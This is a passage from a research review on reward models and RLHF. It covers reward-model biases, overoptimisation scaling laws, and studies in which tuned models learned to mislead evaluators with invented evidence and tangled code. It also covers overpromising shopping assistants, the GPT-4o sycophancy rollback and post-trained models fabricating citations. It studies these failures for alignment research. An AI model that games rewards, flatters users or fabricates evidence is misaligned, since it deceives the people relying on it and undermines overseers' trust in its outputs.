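The reward models in this study were small, with 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the study with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The team trained the models for three passes over the data, even though accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. The results are associations, and because nobody judged matched pairs, they can't show how far the default preference for length exceeds the raters' own.

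### Looking for preferences inside the reward model

The studies so far began with a list of suspected features. Interpretability research tries to identify what a reward model responds to while relying less on such a list.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's top answer was "LOVE", at 4.59, while lower-case "love" scored 4.34. It also ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. A second model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code.

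Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, though a word's frequency doesn't determine whether it's a good answer. Some of this was because positive words are more common, but after the team controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in five of the ten models. It remained in eight when the question was about the worst thing ever.

The team also compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that volunteers had made on a website about which of two things they ranked higher. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers, meaning they put roughly 64% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or roughly 78% of pairs. The models therefore share some departures from these people's views. But the volunteers were self-selected, saw pictures and had not labelled any of the training data, so the gap can't be attributed to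 learning alone. The case is clearer for meaningless strings, since no sensible rater would choose them. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that such strings can outscore good reference answers.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the activity in one layer of a model as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text. Researchers can test whether a feature affects the reward by deleting it and seeing how the score changes.

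*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post, applied sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on hh-rlhf. On simple factual questions, conceding that the user was right raised the reward. Deleting three related features removed only part of the increase. Web addresses lowered the reward so much that a response with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

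A reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* then searched the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940, so the reward model's aversion to them clearly comes from the labels. The raters may have had good reason for this preference if the chatbots often invented addresses. The imbalance for "I don't know" was much smaller, 165 to 230, yet deleting the corresponding feature raised one response's reward by 1.2 points. The reader also warned that the post's test answers were unlike anything in the training data and might make the reward model look cruder than it is on ordinary text. The post's author accepts that the reward model was weak.

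*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a small number of features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations of a reward model's choices and tests them on altered responses. From 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, it identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and putting numbers on uncertainty. Some repairs also act on the model's internals, such as the intervention on format biases in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

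#### What the base model brings

A reward model starts as a language model, and some of its preferences may exist before it is trained on any human ratings. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly than their benchmark positions would predict. In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the reward model chose bold type in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, even though the team had removed all bold type from its training data. That rate is just outside the range expected by chance.

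*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested this directly by training reward models from different base models while controlling the source and quantity of preference data. The reward models still favoured different values, and raters can't explain those differences because the models learned from the same ratings. However, the study was about values, and nobody has yet run the same comparison for length, jargon or confident tone.

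## Experiments that optimise a model against a learned reward

A bias in a reward model does damage only when something optimises against it. The most direct evidence therefore comes from experiments that use a reward model to tune a policy or pick the best of its responses, then measure quality in another way.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran an early experiment of this kind on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and tuned a policy against it with PPO. Moderate tuning produced summaries that people preferred. With much more tuning, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people liked the summaries less.

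Length alone doesn't explain the gains from moderate tuning. OpenAI reports in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* that its own 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles got higher ratings than human-written reference summaries, even after the team controlled for length.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Tracing this decline precisely would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

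Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results they later collected up to N = 60,000.

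Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it was no quicker to exploit the proxy.

The KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

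They also show that ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The fraction is never negative, so selecting for high proxy scores would waste effort on noise but would never make responses worse. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other form, such as a systematic preference for something the gold model didn't value.

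The gold model is itself a learned reward, though, trained on rankings from the InstructGPT labelers, and may reproduce their mistakes. The curves therefore measure only what goes wrong when one reward model is trained to match another, and leave out the raters' errors.

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula fitted about twice as well as a quadratic curve.

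More data raises the ceiling only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It found that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M, up to some constant factor, further optimisation brings nothing. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

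### How much of the gain was length

Gao and colleagues' scores don't show what the policy learned to do. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined one obvious possibility, that it learned to write longer responses. They trained reward models on three open preference datasets and tuned policies for tasks such as answering questions. Much of the increase in reward came from longer responses. A policy trained on a reward that measured only length achieved most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the starting model.

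The improvement is poor evidence that those reward models had learned to recognise quality, since a reward based only on word count would have done nearly as well. This is true whether the longer answers were better or the evaluation shared the reward models' bias towards length. Singhal and colleagues tried many ways to limit length and concluded that the bias came mainly from the reward models, which easily learned it from skewed preference data.

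*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective and found that policies still overoptimised, perhaps more than without it. It also found that smaller models, and models allowed less divergence from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

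A wrong but well-argued answer is harder for readers to spot than an overly long one. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes such wrong answers harder to catch.

The main task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena. In a second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

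People then judged 250 outputs from each model, without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
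|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The acceptance rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect them. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate on story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

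The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the tuned model's outputs, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. But reading a 5,000-token passage, or roughly 3,700 words, in three minutes would take more than 1,200 words a minute, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument and whatever evidence it offered.

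Training changed the model's arguments in ways that suited such readers. Both versions invented evidence, but the untuned model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The tuned model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The untuned model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within an argument, and the tuned model did this less often.

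Tuning also changed the programs the model wrote. In one case, the tuned model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untuned model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one, so the worse program looked better to the evaluator. The tuned model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading.

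To test whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Correctness then improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose much less. On story questions, the arguments remained unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. The persuasiveness therefore came from the flawed reward.

### A reward model that never saw the story

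The flaw in that reward may have been much worse than in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems they found when they read the original paper's code and reran part of it.

On the story questions, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. Wen and colleagues' table of training inputs confirms this for the task-specific model. The policy received only the opening of the story, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened one.

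They reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They also found that their tuned policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions. A policy like this hardly answers the question, and can raise its reward only by arguing better for the letter it has picked.

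Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 to handle the longer texts, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, so the starting accuracy is uncertain, though both sets of figures show an increase.

This is a partial replication, as the team acknowledges. It covers one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. It also changed several things at once, so to separate their effects the team ran the new set-up with the restored text removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose.

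That last run doesn't fit one of their conclusions. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but removing the text again didn't bring it back, so the newer model or the new answer format must have contributed. Part of the problem is that they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance, the policy was still learning to increase its reward without learning to answer, which is reward hacking in the broader sense.

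Wen and colleagues' control experiment also counts against the strongest version of the critique. When the reward was true correctness, the policy became more accurate on story questions, presumably with the same shortened stories. So the policy could still learn something, even if it could not have answered most of the questions.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code and so might explain some of the loss of readability. But Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, and its reward ignored most errors by design.

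Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally. They argued that people who check a model's work often lack complete information, and that the human judges in a similar earlier study had lacked it too. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the choice.

Training with a reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme version of a realistic problem, limited information. Someone with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation, whereas a reward model without the passage can't check anything. The human results are still a valid measurement of these particular policies, and they show that people who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after training than before. But the story-question figures probably overestimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people,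 and Chandna and colleagues say the same of the reported effects in general. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

#### Why a scorer needs the source

The missing story matters beyond this dispute, because no reward model can reward faithfulness to a source it doesn't receive. Suppose that answer A is right according to one story and wrong according to another, and that a policy writes the same argument for A in both cases. A reward model that sees only the question q and the response y must give both the same score. If it has learned perfectly from accurate verdicts, its score can reflect at most

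$$P(\text{correct}\mid q,y)$$

which is how often such a response is right across all the stories that might lie behind it. This probability is higher for answers that are plausible in general and for arguments of the kind that usually accompany correct answers. A detailed quotation would raise it, whether or not the quotation is real.

More preference pairs or more careful raters wouldn't help, because the reward model's input lacks the information that separates the two cases. The same limit applies when an article is too long to fit in that input, or when a chatbot answers from documents that the input leaves out. Lang and colleagues' raters didn't see those documents either.

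### Ratings given before the outcome is known

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat can't yet know whether the product will do what the assistant promised. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such ratings serve as the reward.

In their simulated shop, a customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and chooses between three products. Only the assistant can see the product data, so the customer has to ask about it. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

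In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played customers and chose between pairs of conversations, which produced 10,000 preference pairs for training. As assistants trained on preferences given straight after the conversation, the customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One tuned assistant claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did.

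The team's alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. The simulation uses only the product data, not what the assistant said, so raising the customer's hopes no longer earns reward. The assistant trained this way admitted that no product had the feature, and both the value of purchases and satisfaction rose.

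The team then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Satisfaction is on a scale of 1 to 5, and "regret" is the share of buyers who wanted to return their purchase.

| Assistant trained on | Satisfaction after the chat | Satisfaction after learning the outcome | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

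Immediately after the chat, people rated the two assistants equally well, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. But customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have done better to buy nothing, and their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of what they bought.

Overpromising is unusually easy in this shop because customers have no product page or reviews to consult. The training preferences also came from a language model, so the experiment shows what a policy learns from that model's reactions. The human study confirms only that real customers react similarly to the finished assistants. Overpromising hardly spread to other tasks. On a general test of hallucination, the assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, compared with 0.44 before training. The assistant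 trained with hindsight averaged 0.50.

### Claims that stop depending on the facts

An assistant might make false promises because training has damaged its understanding of the product data, or because its claims no longer depend on that data. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up using the same tuned models. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth.

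They varied the product data about the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often the assistant claimed the product had it.

| Feature in the product data | Claimed as present before RLHF | Claimed as present after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure what the model took to be true, the team asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and read off the probability p that it gave to the feature being present. They then compared p with the claim y in its sales talk, which is 1 if it said the product had the feature and 0 if not. Their "Bullshit Index" is

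$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|\mathrm{corr}(p,y)|$$

so it is near 0 when the claims follow the probabilities and near 1 when they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The team concludes that the model had not become confused about the products so much as less committed to reporting what it had in its data.

That fits the table, but the index can't distinguish general indifference to truth from a strong lean towards yes, because a model that says yes to almost everything leaves little variation in y to correlate with p. The tuned assistant's claims also kept some connection with the facts, since it was still less likely to claim a feature that was absent than one that was present.

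The team also had a language model count four kinds of misleading talk. "Empty rhetoric" is fluent, persuasive text without substance. "Paltering" means using true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. The other two are "weasel words", which are vague qualifiers, and claims without evidence. In the shop, all four increased by 27 to 58 percent after RLHF. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only 8 to 10 percent. These counts are less reliable than the figures on product features, because people barely agreed about which texts contained which kind (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is full agreement).

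Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each kind of statement affected the value of the customer's purchase. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF. Paltering lowered the value by 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it, and claims without evidence lowered it by more than half a point both times. In this setting, then, false or selective information about the product hurt customers more than polish without content did, and RLHF had made such information more common.

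### Where a policy's own fluency comes from

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a tuned model's smooth writing need not come from a reward that favours smooth writing, at least for fluency in the narrow sense of natural, grammatical language. The goal was to tune a model for Norwegian, a language in which most available judges write badly.

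One experiment started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of Norwegian text. After brief training on 1,000 English conversations, the model answered Norwegian prompts, and an LLM judge graded the answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency. Once the model had been tuned on these grades, five native speakers compared its Norwegian with the judge's own. The model won 91.8% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

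The team repeated the training with eight judges and measured fluency with an automatic score that agreed with the native speakers' clear verdicts 85.5% of the time. The judges' fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but the policies they trained all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The judge with the worst Norwegian produced a policy that scored 93.1. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was 0.067, which is only a rough guide with eight judges. The narrow range of the policies' scores is stronger evidence that a judge's fluency had little effect on its policy's.

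Samuel and colleagues suggest that fluency held up because the policy trained only on text it had written itself. This agrees with the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the reward changes only the probabilities of the starting model's responses. If nearly all of those responses are fluent, the judge's reward can make the more correct ones more likely without making the language worse. By contrast, the same starting model became less fluent when the team trained it to imitate machine-translated answers. The native speakers preferred the policy trained with the judge in 67.5% of comparisons with the imitator.

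So fluent output is not evidence that a reward model favours fluency, and a reward aimed at content needn't make a model write worse. The study doesn't cover length, formatting or confidence of tone, which can vary widely among fluent responses, so a reward could still select for them. The judges also saw a good reference answer to each prompt, which most reward models don't, and could compare the policy's content with it.

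## What released models show

Released models show how tuned systems behave with real users, which small policies trained for an experiment can't. But it is hard to tell what caused a behaviour, because developers rarely publish their rewards and a new version usually combines changes to the data, the rewards and much else. Developers sometimes explain what they changed, which helps narrow down the cause. Some developers of open models also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears.

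### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* mentions a case Bloomberg reported, in which ChatGPT gave lines celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations.

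OpenAI tunes its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

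Changes to a reward that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the original reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.3 points in favour of the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.2 after either change alone, but the flattering one leads by 0.1 after both. If the two answers start out equally likely and the tilt strength is 10, the probability of the flattering answer is 12% after one change and 73% after both.

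OpenAI's checks before release were mostly positive. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who got it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But those tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the update had added to the reward, so a good result was little evidence that the approval was deserved.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the user feedback, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began the rollback, which took about 24 hours.

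OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This approach resembles the hindsight feedback that helped Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a false answer they never check.

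This is unusually direct evidence, because the developer connects a change in reward to a change in a widely used product. However, OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and neither post compares the update with a version trained without the new signal. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also came from the people who had asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to do the most harm in that situation. The model failed more in judgement than in wording, because it endorsed things it shouldn't have, and many users approved.

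### How Arena corrects votes for style

Votes on Arena offer a larger sample of what users approve of. In August 2024 the group that ran it tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β, and adds terms for style. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k\propto\frac{f_{A,k}-f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k}+f_{B,k}}$$

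where f is the answer's length in tokens or its number of headers, bold phrases or lists, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, before a final rescaling that makes the features comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling sets each feature's standard deviation to 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The advantage is modest, but many models on the leaderboard were close together, and some moved a long way in the ranking.

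| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to joint first. The top model stayed on top in both rankings, so style can't explain everything voters liked. LMSYS says Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

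Correcting for length and formatting can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it includes reasoning the voter needed, and LMSYS acknowledges that its observational analysis can't rule this out. If voters believe a confident mistake, the mistake still raises the model's estimated strength, because the regression has no term for accuracy. A corrected rank estimates how popular a model would be if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting.

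In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to label the tone of each response from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Very negative responses beat them slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After Arena corrected for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. As before, the cheerful answers may also have been better ones.

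Llama 4 comes closer to showing what happens when a developer aims at such votes. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta had customised the experimental version to optimise for human preference and should have said so more clearly. By Arena's estimate, that version owed part of its rank to formatting and an expressive manner. Meta's method isn't public, and the drop in rank doesn't show that the customised model was less accurate.

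Correcting for style does not remove the effects of other kinds of tailoring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to Arena's data, all of which let some developers fit their models to the leaderboard. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has since 30 July 2026 also offered rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

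### Invented citations before and after post-training

Invented citations are a good test of whether reward signals track substance or appearance, because a made-up reference looks real until someone looks it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counted invented citations at successive stages of training. He registered his predictions and analyses before querying any model.

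The test had 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. The test covered twelve checkpoints, four from each of three open model families. The four were a base model trained only to continue text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version then trained with DPO, and the final release. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 responses. The citations were checked against databases and by an LLM judge with web access, and a response counted as fabricated if any of its citations was fabricated.

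On the obscure questions, the estimated share of responses with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. These figures apply only to that third of the questions, though the abstract presents them as a general result. The rate also rose steeply on the other questions. Base models invented fewer citations partly because they cited less often. In one model family, 5.3% of the base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final release's.

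Most of the rise came before any preference training. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers and 17 times as high after DPO, and they didn't change further in the final release. Fine-tuning on examples involves no reward, so a learned reward can't have caused this part of the rise directly. It might have done so indirectly, since the examples can come from models that developers have already tuned. OpenAI describes its examples as written by "humans or existing models".

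Citations per response rose by 53% to 75% across the three model families between the fine-tuned and DPO checkpoints, then stayed nearly flat. If preference training taught these models anything about sources, it may have taught them to provide more.

#### Asking for sources

The largest effect came from the prompt. When the question asked for at least two citations, fabrication in post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because most of their responses no longer cited anything. The difference between these two changes is 47.8 percentage points. Post-trained models fabricated in 45% of responses to another prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the effect.

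Naboulsi later added three checkpoints. The rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before, but a new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7%, up from 47.8%). Fabrication therefore does not fall in every base model, and the overall difference shrank to 41.5 points.

A simpler explanation than reward hacking is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model told to cite sources will invent some if it can't look any up. Naboulsi accepts that his study can't distinguish this explanation from his own. Only the results from the neutral prompt are hard to explain this way. Post-trained models still fabricated sources about a third of the time with that prompt, which didn't ask for citations, though many of the questions were about particular works and could have invited them.

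#### The prediction that failed

The results did not support his main prediction, that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real work exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With twelve checkpoints, each training stage multiplied the odds of fabrication 1.09 times as much on obscure questions as on well-known ones, and the confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) included 1, meaning no difference. That design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to his prediction.

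A reward that favoured citations would raise fabrication on every kind of question, so the failed prediction counts mainly against a more selective form of reward hacking. But one would also expect a general rise from instruction-following, or from imitating example answers that contain references. Had the prediction held, it would have been the best evidence for distinguishing these explanations.

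#### A scorer that counts sources

Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used four surface features of a response's citations: their number, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. Trained on one model series and tested on another, it scored the final release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties. The scorer therefore relied almost entirely on the number of citations rather than on how scholarly they looked.

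This shows that a reward for the number of sources would favour the models that invent more of them, but not that any developer used such a reward. The scorer's training data mixed base and post-trained responses and apparently included no human preferences, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate how often people or ordinary reward models would prefer the fabricating model.

The absolute rates are also uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the judge. The judge flagged 78% of the ones he considered fabricated, along with some real ones. It also became more prone to flagging citations partway through the run, although he found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The effect of asking for sources is 47.8 points with a later correction for citations the databases had wrongly accepted, and 33.5 points in the analysis as registered, without that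 correction.

Most importantly, Naboulsi compared checkpoints that other people had trained and never changed a reward himself, so he can't say which part of the training caused his results. The results also don't extend to closed commercial models, which he didn't test. He cites earlier research that found 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references were fabricated, but only 18% of GPT-4's, so commercial post-training has not prevented improvement from one model to the next.

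### The "AI-like" style of post-trained models

Chatbots often share a recognisable style, with polished phrasing, affirming remarks and very regular structure. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested whether post-training produces it. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so length couldn't explain the results.

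They measured style in two ways. The first was how much of the wording also appears in a large collection of text from before 2023. Human continuations overlapped most and post-trained ones least in all five genres. The second was how often commercial and academic detectors classified a text as AI-written. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of post-trained continuations but only 9.2% of base ones, although both were machine-written.

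Part of that difference came from the prompts, which were in a chat format for the post-trained models but not for the base models. When three pairs of models received the same plain text, the post-trained versions were still flagged 31 to 90 percentage points more often. Neither measure captures quality, and unusual wording isn't necessarily worse.

#### Removing the style

To reduce the style, Anand and colleagues compared the models' internal activity as they wrote. They averaged it for the post-trained model and for its base model, and took the difference as a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the post-trained model wrote, they removed the part of its internal state h that lay along this direction:

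$$h\;\leftarrow\;h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Twenty-five example prompts were enough to find the direction. Removing it lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven models, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In the final Tulu and OLMo models, removing the direction lowered the detection rate by only about 6 points.

A language model then graded the texts from 1 to 5. Post-training had raised fluency by 1.69 points and relevance to the prompt by 2.82. After the removal, the texts kept about half of the fluency gain (0.81) and almost four fifths of the relevance gain (2.22). So some of the polish can be removed while keeping most of the gain in relevance. The separation isn't clean, however. An ornate story about a storm became plain and readable, but an academic essay lost its grammar. The team didn't systematically check whether the remaining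 claims were true.

#### When the style appears

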